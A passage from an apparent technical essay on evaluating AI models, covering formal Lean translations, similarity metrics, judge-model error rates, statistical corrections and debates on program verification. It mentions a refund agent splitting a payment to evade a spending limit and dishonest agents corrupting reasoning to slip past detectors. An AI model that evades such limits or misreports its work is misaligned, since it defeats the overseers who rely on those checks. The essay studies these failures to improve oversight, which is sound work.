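- There is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- If K is not empty, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Only the first version is faithful to the theorem. The second is false when K is empty, because there is then no x to choose. The third is true but trivial, because x can simply be y. A model that had to prove the third version could do so in one line, and Lean would accept the proof even though it doesn't establish the famous theorem.

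*FaithformBench* (2026) calls it error induction when a true statement becomes false, as in the second version, and semantic drift when the meaning changes in some other way, as in the third. It also describes silent correction, in which the translation makes a false statement true. Trying to prove the translated statement helps catch error induction, because someone may find a counterexample. It helps less with the third version, where the only warning is a suspiciously short proof.

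Silent correction is especially harmful if the evaluator wants to find mistakes. Experts checked translations from *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. They judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). When a student's mistake stopped the Lean code from compiling, the software sometimes repaired the mistake along with the code, even though it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

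### How often formal statements are unfaithful

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as acceptable if it compiled, meaning that it was well-formed Lean, and if two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. In a random sample of 59 translations, the result matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers 54 times.

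An agent built on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled. The judges accepted 131. Human reviewers examined the 67 rejected and confirmed that 54 were unfaithful, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled had the wrong meaning. Lean's error messages raised the number that compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the test of meaning.

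Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Two models, including Claude Opus 5.5, then took a closer look at the 54 rejected translations that compiled and found only four genuine errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own translations, but the result still suggests that the older judge was less reliable than the translators it was judging.

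Experts writing by hand also make mistakes. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main results of 50 recent papers into Lean, without proofs. They reviewed every statement in depth, then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false as written. One theorem failed when a quantity was 1, because the logarithm of that quantity was then zero.

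Browning and colleagues corrected the errors before release, and nobody has found another since. They note that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, has needed 511 corrections.

By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems. The case for formal checks is strong here because the human work doesn't grow with the number of proofs. Experts review the 50 statements once, and Lean can then check any number of submissions, including proofs too long for a person to read. A judge model would have to read every proof. The advantage disappears when a model writes both the statement and its proof, because each new statement then has to be checked against the claimed result. If a judge model does that checking, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, the evaluation still depends on a judge, though the judge has much less to read.

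### Measuring similarity with a fixed formula

Evaluators who want to keep free-text answers but avoid a judge can use a fixed formula to measure how close a reply is to a reference answer. The simplest formula divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both. "The dose is safe" and "The dose is not safe" score 80% because they share four of five words, although they have opposite meanings. "This amount will do no harm" shares no words with "The dose is safe" but means roughly the same thing.

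Embeddings are meant to compare texts by meaning. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. The model is trained to give similar directions to texts with similar meanings, so the angle between two directions measures how different the texts are.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such measures detect changes in meaning. Groups of eight honest and two dishonest agents assessed claims about the climate. The dishonest agents reached the same verdict as the honest majority but corrupted the reasoning. Some widened or narrowed the claim, for example by changing its time span, and others substituted an argument that the evidence didn't support. Each formula scored how far an agent's statement was from the others' statements, while GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored how well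 the evidence supported the statement.

| Measure | Chance of ranking a corrupted statement as more suspicious than an honest one | Corrupted statements caught when 5% of honest ones fail |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between embeddings | 62–74% | 0–8% |
| Shared words | 87–98% | 38–80% |
| GPT-4o as a judge (smaller test) | 78–88% | 10–50% |

The embeddings did little better than chance on the harder attacks, since guessing would score 50% in the middle column. They failed mainly because honest agents differed widely. In a sample of ten claims, a tenth of the honest statements were at least 0.99 radians from the centre of the group, while typical corrupted statements were 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. A cutoff strict enough to catch most of the corruption would also reject many honest statements.

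Comparing shared words worked much better, but it measures conformity, and ten agents can make the same false claim in the same words. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the measure by copying the honest agents' vocabulary while reversing the meaning. In a second experiment, they compared corrupted statements with faithful paraphrases and summaries. The embeddings ranked a random pair correctly 74% of the time, compared with 64% for the best word-based measure. Which formula works better therefore depends on whether honest writers use the same words, and an evaluator of free text can't assume they do.

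Embeddings aren't perfectly reproducible either. When Xu and colleagues recomputed them in a second software environment, some numbers changed by up to 0.00000036. This hardly affects a score, but any change produces a different hash, and a reply close to the cutoff could get a different verdict. Integer arithmetic, which Sable and FlashProve use for language models, could solve this, though it wouldn't make the embeddings track meaning any better. Counting shared words gives the same result on every machine.

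Restricting the form of the answers had a larger effect than changing the formula. When Xu and colleagues limited answers to six words, the typical distance of honest statements from the centre fell from 0.43 to 0.02 radians, while corrupted ones stayed at about 0.69. However, they tested only eight claims, with cruder attacks. The honest answers also became nearly identical, so a program could have compared the text directly, without embeddings.

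### Which questions can be converted

Evaluators can often make a question checkable by asking for a number, a program or a formal proof instead of an explanation. The table gives examples of what a fixed program can decide and what it leaves open.

| Question | What a program can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the calculation right? | Whether the number matches | Whether the wording has only one reading |
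| Does the code do what the user asked? | Whether it passes tests or has a proved property | Whether the tests or property match the request |
| Has the model proved the theorem? | Every step of a Lean proof | Whether the formal statement is faithful |
| Did an agent break a spending limit? | The total in the payment log | Whether it evaded the limit in a way the rule doesn't cover |
| Is the reply harmful? | Whether it contains listed words or chemicals | Whether the instructions would work and add real danger |
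| Is the reply honest? | Whether a claim about an action matches a log | Whether the model misled the user with true statements |
| Is the advice good? | Whether a dose is within a stated range | Whether the advice suits this person |

Formal checks are easier to write for actions than for words. The refund agent that split $900 into two payments would have failed a rule limiting each customer's total refunds to $500 without approval. But someone has to think of that rule first, and the agent could still evade it by sending the second payment to another account. Some unsafe actions in Koomullil's file test passed for a similar reason.

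The poison recipe in a short story is much harder to check formally. A program could search for the name of the poison, but it would flag a toxicology textbook and miss a recipe that describes the substance without naming it. More rules would help with known cases, but no list of rules can determine whether a new set of instructions would work. A judge that understands the story can try to assess this, though it sometimes gets the answer wrong.

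A formal check can replace only part of the judge's work in assessing honesty. If an agent reports that all its tests passed, a program can compare the report with the log. But it can't easily detect a summary that mentions every success and leaves out the one failure that mattered to the user. The best advice may also depend on facts about the user that no specification lists in advance.

An evaluator that asked only checkable questions would therefore learn a lot about what a model can do but much less about how it treats people. It could certify a mathematics score with almost no doubt about the verdicts, but it could not produce the 4% in the running example. A developer could publish the mathematics score and let readers assume that a model so reliable in mathematics is also safe. After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI pointed to GDPval, a test in which professionals write the tasks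 and trained reviewers grade the work as a whole. OpenAI called this approach expensive but increasingly necessary.

One evaluation can include both kinds of question. A program could decide every item that has a sound specification and send the rest to a judge. The evaluator would then report the two scores separately. If the developer combined them into one score, a large number of easy formal checks could hide a poor result on the few hundred replies that needed judgement.

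## The case for trusting a judge on its measured record

An evaluator who wants to know how often a model's replies are harmful will usually still need a judge model, and nobody can follow how that judge reaches its verdicts. Doctors are in a similar position with many blood tests. Few could explain the chemistry in detail, but they know how often a test misses a disease and how often it gives a false alarm, because somebody tried it on patients whose condition was already known. Supporters of this approach would likewise run a judge model on replies that have reference labels, publish its error rates and use them to interpret its scores.

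The 4% in the running example is then a measurement, and readers need to know how far off the judge's measurements usually are.

### Opacity and reliability

The philosopher Paul Humphreys described the underlying problem in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the elements that matter for justifying its results. It is essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, which have far too many steps for anyone to inspect, but the definition also fits judge models. Proving the computation doesn't remove the opacity, so a reader who checks a Sable proof still won't know why the judge called a poison recipe harmless.

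Juan Durán and Nico Formanek accept that some processes will always be opaque, but argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can still be justified in trusting them. They start from process reliabilism, a theory that Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can justifiably believe that there is a tree ahead without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. It allows researchers to trust a simulation if they have good evidence that it is reliable, and it names four sources of such evidence:

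- verification and validation, which test whether the program computes what its designers intended and whether the results match the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the model
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods
- expert knowledge

For a judge model, an execution proof would count as verification, while validation would require a comparison with reference labels.

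The best-known objection to reliabilism is the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out in 1998. Any verdict can be classed under many types of process, and each type can have a different accuracy rate. The verdict on the poison story is a verdict by this judge, a verdict on chemistry and a verdict on fiction. The judge might be right about 98% of all replies, 90% of those about chemistry and only 55% of stories that contain working recipes. Reliabilism seems to require choosing one of these figures, and a developer would naturally choose the highest.

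James Beebe's response, proposed in 2004, is to use the broadest type that can't be divided further in a way that affects reliability. An evaluator would therefore separate fiction from other replies if the judge's error rates differ between them, and keep dividing until it makes no difference to those rates. In practice, evaluators can divide replies only by features they have thought of, and they soon run out of labelled replies. But this is much less of a problem for estimating the total share of harmful replies than for trusting a single verdict. To correct the 4%, the evaluator needs only the average error rates over the 10,000 replies, provided that the labelled replies contain the same mix. A good average record therefore supports the claim that about 3% of the replies are harmful better than it supports the claim that one particular story is harmless.

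### What the error rates do to the 4%

Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. Suppose this judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% when tested against reference labels.

Let π be the true share of harmful replies. The judge flags 80% of the harmful replies and 2% of the harmless ones, so the share it flags is

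p = 0.80π + 0.02(1 − π).

The developer published p = 0.04. Solving for π gives

π = (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

About 256 of the 10,000 replies are therefore harmful. The judge flags 205 of them and misses 51. It also wrongly flags 195 harmless replies. Almost half of its flags are wrong, even though it passes 98% of harmless replies, because there are 38 harmless replies for every harmful one.

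The result depends heavily on specificity. The table keeps sensitivity at 80% and the published score at 4%.

| Specificity | Estimated share of harmful replies | False flags | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.8% | 96 | 76 |
| 98% | 2.6% | 195 | 51 |
| 97% | 1.3% | 296 | 26 |
| 96% | 0% | 400 | 0 |

Lowering the specificity from 98% to 97% halves the estimate. At 96%, false alarms alone would account for all 400 flags. At 95%, the formula gives a negative number, which means the measured specificity can't be right for these replies. Sensitivity matters less in this example. If it were 60% instead of 80%, with specificity at 98%, the estimate would rise from 2.6% to 3.4%.

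A proof that the judge flagged 400 replies would be equally valid in every row of the table. Under a regulator's limit of 3% harmful replies, the model would pass if the judge's specificity were 98% and fail if it were 99%, and the proof would not show which figure was correct.

### Correcting the total with a labelled sample

A simpler method avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2023 as prediction-powered inference.

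1. The judge scores all 10,000 replies and flags 4%.
2. People label a random sample of the same replies, say 500.
3. The evaluator calculates the judge's average error on the sample and subtracts it from the 4%.

Suppose the judge flagged 20 of the 500 replies. The panel decides that 10 of those flags are false and that the judge missed 3 harmful replies, so 13 replies are harmful. The judge overcounted by 7 in 500, or 1.4%, and the corrected figure is 2.6%. At the oncologist's rate given earlier, 500 labels would cost $12,500.

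In general, with 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless", the estimate is

(average of J over all replies) + (average of H − J over the labelled sample).

The method also gives a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true figure in, say, 95% of such evaluations. This guarantee holds however bad the judge is, because a bad judge makes the range wider instead of putting it in the wrong place. But the labelled replies have to be a reasonably large random sample of the ones the judge scored, the labels have to be right, and nobody may have used them to adjust the judge. If reviewers label whichever replies look most worrying, the guarantee no longer applies.

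An unbiased correction can still make poor use of the judge's verdicts. With the error rates in the running example, 500 labels plus the verdicts are about as precise as 512 labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The best weight here is about a half, because about half of the flags are right. With that weight, the 500 labels plus the verdicts are about as precise as 830 labels alone.

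### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024), Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of reference labels needed by more than half.

To illustrate the proof, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time, so the judge makes 100 mistakes. The most useful judge with that accuracy would flag all 100 wrong answers, along with 100 correct ones by mistake. The 800 answers it passes are all correct, so labelling them adds nothing. But only half of the 200 flagged answers are wrong, so a person has to check each one to find out which.

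The number of random labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of "yes" times the probability of "no". Without the judge, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With the judge, only the flagged fifth of the answers is uncertain, so the variance falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 44% fewer labels are needed.

If the model is wrong on a share q of the questions, the same argument gives a variance of q(1 − q) without the judge and q/2 with it. The variance with the judge is therefore 1/(2(1 − q)) times the variance without it, which is always more than half. A judge that missed some of the wrong answers, or made more mistakes, would leave more uncertainty. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt found that the savings in practice were smaller than this limit.

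The limit matters especially for safety tests, because a judge has to be extremely accurate to make fewer mistakes than a model that is rarely harmful. In the running example, the judge makes 246 mistakes and the tested model gives 256 harmful replies, so the judge is only slightly more accurate than the model. Even with the best weighting, using the judge saves about 40% of the labels.

The proof assumes that people label a random sample. An evaluator can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by labelling flagged replies at a higher rate and adjusting for this in the calculation. With the error rates above, the best split of 500 labels would be about 111 flagged replies and 389 that the judge passed. The resulting estimate would be as precise as one from about 1,540 random labels. To plan such a sample, the evaluator must already have a rough idea of the judge's error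 rates.

The more serious difficulty is with the newest models, which may be better than any available judge and perhaps most available labellers. Evaluators most need cheap verdicts on these models, but a judge can save them the least there.

### Judges that abstain

Correcting a total doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. Jaehun Jung, Faeze Brahman and Yejin Choi address single verdicts in *Trust or Escalate* (2024), where a judge gives a verdict only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it passes the item to a stronger and more expensive judge, which may also abstain.

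The evaluator sets the confidence threshold using items that people have already labelled. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, testing each time whether the accepted verdicts agree with people often enough, and stops at the first failure. This guarantees that, with high probability, the accepted verdicts will match human ones at a chosen rate, such as 80%. To estimate confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times with examples of different people's preferences, as if it were several annotators, and measure how often the answers agree.

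One test of the method used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two replies. On a subset where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while giving a verdict on almost 80% of the comparisons.

The guarantee holds only if new items come from the same source as the labelled ones. It also concerns average agreement, which is a weak standard for rare harms. In the running example, a program that called every reply harmless would agree with the panel 97.4% of the time. An evaluator would need a separate guarantee for the replies the judge passes, for example that at most 0.2% of them are harmful, and would have to send the remaining replies to people. The judge is likely to abstain on hard cases such as the poison story, so leaving those cases out could inflate the published percentage.

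Any judge can make fewer mistakes by answering less often, so Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, compared methods that answered the same share of questions. They studied programs that language models had written to simulate processes such as loan applications, and used the programs to predict what would happen if something changed. Programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers, or 4.4% of the total. Accepting only programs that reproduced the recorded history left 207 wrong answers. Vouch, a tool that adds fixed tests of the particular change, left 5 while accepting answers to 80.1% of the questions. At the same acceptance rate, judges based on Claude Haiku let more wrong answers through, though stronger judges did as well as Vouch on small samples.

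One of the programs also shows how a perfect record can mislead. Every applicant in the historical data had taken exactly one day to fill in a form, and the program, which fixed the time at one day, reproduced every recorded outcome. But when Abdul-Muumin and colleagues asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, the program still allowed a full day. A judge could likewise have an excellent record on labelled replies and still misjudge a working recipe in a story, if none of those replies included one.

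Abstaining also loses correct answers. On the platform where Vouch helped most, it rejected 123 of the 2,052 correct answers that the history check had accepted. When the researchers changed the rules by adding one worker, Vouch accepted no answers at all, while a simple comparison with a language model's own answer accepted nearly half of them with no errors. Vouch also lacks the kind of statistical guarantee that Jung and colleagues provide.

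### What recent tests of judges found

Researchers often report agreement between a judge and people as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge in the running example agrees with the reference labels on 97.5% of replies. But two raters who flagged 4% and 2.6% of replies at random would agree 93.6% of the time, so the judge's kappa is only about 0.61.

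Judges can do much better on some tasks. *CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about consumer complaints, hospital discharge notes and police reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer matched a reference answer. Two researchers reviewed 750 of the outputs, 250 from each field, and their decisions agreed with the judge's at a kappa of 0.91 overall and between 0.88 and 0.93 in the individual fields.

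This is good evidence that a judge can compare a short answer with a known correct one, but weaker evidence that the accepted answers are right, because the rubric is very lenient. If the correct answer is records 283 and 285, the judge is instructed to accept an answer of 1, 2 and 283. According to the paper's appendix, the reviewers recorded whether they agreed with the judge's decision. People who see a verdict first are more likely to agree with it than people who label the answer independently. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reduce their dependence on the judge by giving credit only if an accepted answer also shares words with the reference.

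Judges do worse when they have to check reasoning. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find several proofs of the same conclusion, then compared ways of checking those proofs against human experts' verdicts. Three judge models agreed with the experts on 71% to 84% of proofs, even though they could see reference proofs. In another method, a language model translated each step into formal logic and the theorem prover Prover9 checked it. This method agreed with the experts on about 95% of proofs without reference proofs. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 71.5% as a judge and 95.2% as the translator, so most of the improvement must have come from the checking method rather than a better model.

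In one faulty proof, a model inferred a condition called "controlled" from two others, "operational" and "dispensers". The puzzle included a rule connecting the three, but the proof never cited it. Prover9 rejected the step, while the judge models accepted it, apparently filling in the missing rule. Wu and colleagues regard this as a systematic bias towards proofs that sound plausible, though they illustrate it with only one case. If most judges fill in missing rules, asking a second judge won't help much. Wu and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake, in which DeepSeek rejected a valid step because it combined several inferences.

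Splitting the judge's task into parts can improve its record. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) had people label 80 solutions to olympiad-level problems. A single judge that assessed each solution as a whole agreed poorly with their labels. The researchers then used five judges, each answering a narrower question.

| What the judge checked | Accuracy |
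|---|---|
| Final answer | 100% |
| Conclusions drawn only from a few examples | 91% |
| Gaps in the logic | 96% |
| Improper rounding | 96% |
| Arithmetic | 71% |

A solution had to pass all five judges, whose accuracy averaged 91%. If their mistakes were independent, all five verdicts would be right for only about 60% of solutions.

Grok 3 mini got the right final answer on 71.5% of the test problems, but only 6% of its solutions passed all five judges. The judge that looked for logical gaps passed only 19.5% of the solutions, and it had agreed with people 96% of the time. The unreliable arithmetic judge passed 91%, so it was not the main reason for the drop. The drop is therefore probably mostly real, but Sheng and colleagues didn't correct the 6% for the judges' errors, and 80 solutions are too few to do so precisely.

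### Judges that favour their own family

A developer may use one of its own models as the judge, and that judge may be more lenient toward models from the same developer. Xie and Wang (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, tested eight possible judges on 100 tasks. Ten models had tried to fill in missing steps in proofs about computer code, and the two researchers agreed on a label for each attempt. The judges' accuracy ranged from 80.9% to 92.7%. The table shows how often six of the judges accepted a wrong attempt.

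| Judge | Wrong attempts accepted, same family | Wrong attempts accepted, other families | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 8.4% | +9.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 9.8% | +7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 2.2% | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.7% | 7.5% | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 10.3% | −6.8 |

Self-preference is therefore not a general rule, and the two Gemini models differ in opposite directions. A positive difference doesn't have to mean favouritism either, because one family's wrong attempts may be closer to correct and so harder to reject. But it affects a comparison in the same way whatever its cause. Suppose two models each get 300 of 1,000 tasks wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 54 of the wrong attempts would pass if they came from a Claude model and only 25 if they came from another company's. If the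 judge treated correct attempts alike, the Claude model would score almost three points higher even though both models got the same number of tasks right.

Xie and Wang chose GPT-5 mini, the most accurate of the eight, as their judge. Its measured accuracy of 92.7% may be slightly too high, since they used the same 100 tasks to choose the judge and to measure it. Its accuracy also varied from 86% to 99% depending on which model had written the attempt, which is an example of the generality problem. An evaluator who worried only about missed harm might prefer GPT-5.2, which never accepted a wrong attempt. But GPT-5.2 was right about only 78% of the attempts it had written itself, so it must have rejected many correct ones.

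One possible cause of self-preference is that models can recognise their own writing. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found evidence of this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). When they trained models to better recognise their own text, the models' preference for it also grew.

### Errors that judge and judged share

A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues,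 also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they improve, and that a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble the judge.

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions wrong, and the judge marks an answer as correct if it would have given the same one. The judge also gets 20% of the questions wrong. If its mistakes were unrelated to the model's, it would be wrong on about 40 of those 200 questions. With three wrong options per question, it would pick the model's wrong answer on about 13 of them. But if the judge finds the same questions hard, it might be wrong on 100 of the 200 and give the same wrong answer on 60. It would then accept more than four times as many wrong answers, although its accuracy is still 80%.

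Using several judges doesn't solve this. If three judges each miss 20% of harmful replies independently, a majority vote misses about 10%. If they all miss the same replies, the vote still misses 20%, and their agreement makes the result look more certain than it is.

Prediction-powered inference handles shared errors as long as people label a sample of the tested model's own replies, because the shared errors then appear in that sample at their true rate. A judge's record on other models' replies does not protect against these errors. A record measured on ordinary replies also does not apply to replies written to fool the judge.

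### When the labellers disagree

The approach depends on reference labels, and people often disagree about them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that when two people compared chatbots' replies and each had a preference, they agreed 81% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was more accurate than the people, because a judge that always chose the more popular reply would agree with a typical person more often than two typical people agree with each other.

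People agree much more when they have something definite to check. Three reviewers of the *CIPHER* questions could see the database query and its result when they decided whether each template was sound, and the kappa between any two of them was at least 0.93. Judgements of harm are closer to the chatbot comparisons, since they depend on what a reader would do with a reply and how much danger is acceptable.

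Labelling errors matter most when harm is rare. If the panel in the running example labelled 1% of the harmless replies as harmful, that would add about 97 false cases to the 256 real ones. The corrected figure would be 3.5% instead of 2.6%, and the statistical guarantee would apply to the wrong number.

Disagreement among labellers can make an even larger difference. Suppose three people labelled each of the 500 sampled replies. All three called 8 of them harmful, two of the three called another 5 harmful, and only one called a further 9 harmful. The corrected figure is 2.6% by majority vote (13 replies), 1.6% if the evaluator counts only unanimous labels, and 4.4% if a single vote is enough, which is higher than the judge's original score. A cautious evaluator might reasonably choose the single-vote rule for poison recipes and the majority rule for rude language. Because the statistics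 don't determine which rule to use, the evaluator has to publish its choice along with the judge's error rates.

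## Whether a proof can reach a claim about meaning

Every estimate of a judge's error rate depends on labels from people who may disagree. A proof that a reply is harmful, not just that a judge called it harmful, would remove that dependence. Between 1979 and 1989, computer scientists had a similar argument about program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program does what it should. Critics attacked it on three grounds, some of which matter much more than others for the 4%.

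### Fetzer's objection: computers are physical

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that the idea of verifying programs rests on an ambiguity. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but they can learn how a program running on a computer behaves only from experience, because it is part of a physical system. Fetzer concluded that no method can guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability, even in theory.

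Ten researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), that nobody in their field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had, by writing that people could in principle work out from a program's text all the consequences of running it. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise reports a different argument from Bevier and two colleagues. They conceded that a physical logic gate doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but said that anyone who denies a useful connection between the two has to reject physics as well.

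Barwise thought Fetzer distinguished a computer from a mathematical model of it more clearly than his opponents did, but didn't share Fetzer's pessimism. A proof about the model is reliable evidence about the machine to the extent that the model fits, and models of computers fit unusually well. *Program and Code* (Hähnle, 2022) calls the mathematical object a "program" and the thing that is executed "code". Fetzer later wrote in a newsgroup post that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so the two sides disagreed less than they appeared to in their letters.

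Experience since then favours the verifiers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, on random programs. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, and found bugs only in parts that the proof didn't cover. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) considers Fetzer's argument valid only against people who think a proof makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof, still test its speed, its unverified configurations and whether its interface is the one they intended.

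Fetzer's objection is even weaker against a cryptographic proof of a judge's run. Program verification predicts what a machine will do, whereas FlashProve checks a result after the machine has produced it. If a faulty GPU miscalculated one of the 10,000 verdicts, the numbers would no longer satisfy the equations, and the proof would fail. The developer's hardware therefore doesn't have to be reliable. The reader's computer does have to be reliable, but the reader can repeat the check on another one. The objection applies more strongly to secure hardware, because its guarantee assumes that a physical chip behaves like its design, and someone who taps the memory connections can break that assumption.

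### Smith's objection: the specification may not fit the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of the software's correctness would probably not have prevented the false alarm.

Designers write both the specification and the program in terms of a simplified model of the world. The model behind the Thule system, for example, left out the moon. A proof shows that the program meets the specification, but not that the model includes everything that matters. Smith wanted computer scientists to call what such a proof shows "relative consistency" rather than "correctness".

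Even simple specifications can miss what their authors want. Smith imagines a program that has to split a number C into two factors:

- The specification asks for A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14.
- The author adds that neither A nor B may be 1. The program returns −1 and −14.

Both answers satisfy the specification as written, so a proof of correctness would be valid for either. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives an extreme example in which the specification is true whatever happens, so a one-step proof shows that any program meets it. Ladkin uses the example to refute Fetzer's claim that verification is impossible, but because such a proof is worthless, the example also supports Smith.

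The usual reply, that specifications are easier to get right than programs, holds for sorting a list but not for "harmful". Crocker (2019), in *Fetzer*, notes that specifications are shorter and that their languages are designed with safety in mind, so they should contain fewer errors. A specification for sorting only has to require that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. But when Smith tries to specify a refrigerator, he finds hundreds of requirements nobody would think to write down, such as that it shouldn't be a cold plastic bag. Written contracts work because readers fill the gaps with common sense, which the programs of 1985 lacked.

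Judge models now supply some of that common sense, which is why evaluators can give them a rubric in ordinary language. But nobody has a proof about how well a judge supplies it. The execution claim, y = J(x, r), refers only to the judge, the reply and the rubric, not to poisons or people, so Smith's objection applies to it in full.

Smith's view has also gained support among verification researchers. Nancy Leveson signed the 1989 letter against Fetzer. In a later column, which the blogger egdaylight quotes, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that unsafe requirements cause virtually all accidents involving software.

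### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis: who reads the proof?

A mathematical proof can also be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues discuss its proof, rework it and use the result. They think nobody would do this for a program proof, which is long, shallow and dull. They imagine a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification, and predict that for real software the verifier's message "will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

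A programmer with ten years' experience of statistical software agreed in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) and couldn't recall any case where a proof would have been useful. Barwise was more hopeful. He expected better programming languages to make proofs easier and thought automatic checking might weed out faulty ones.

Automatic checking has since answered much of the objection. Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. The seL4 team announced its proof in 2009, which took about 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code. A small program checks every step, so people can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement. Similarly, nobody needs to read an 18.78 MB FlashProve proof, as long as experts have examined the verifier.

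Two of the paper's other arguments don't depend on who reads the proof. One is that people's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal too. When a translation into Lean states a different theorem from the one intended, the error occurs at the same step.

De Millo and colleagues also point out that a match between program and specification is useful evidence only if people produced the two independently. In practice, programmers adjust each to fit the other. An evaluator can make the same mistake with a judge by rewriting the rubric whenever it conflicts with the judge's verdicts. The verdicts will eventually match the rubric perfectly, but only because the rubric now describes what the judge does.

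### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns only what programs compute, though people sometimes cite it as a mathematical reason why no proof can reach meaning. The theorem is about "semantic" properties of programs, and in programming that word refers to a program's behavior. For example, "this judge returns 'harmless' for every reply that contains the word 'fiction'" is a semantic property. In ordinary language, semantics is about what sentences mean, such as what the world has to be like for "this recipe would kill an adult" to be true.

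By Rice's theorem, if some programs compute a function with a given property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its function has that property.

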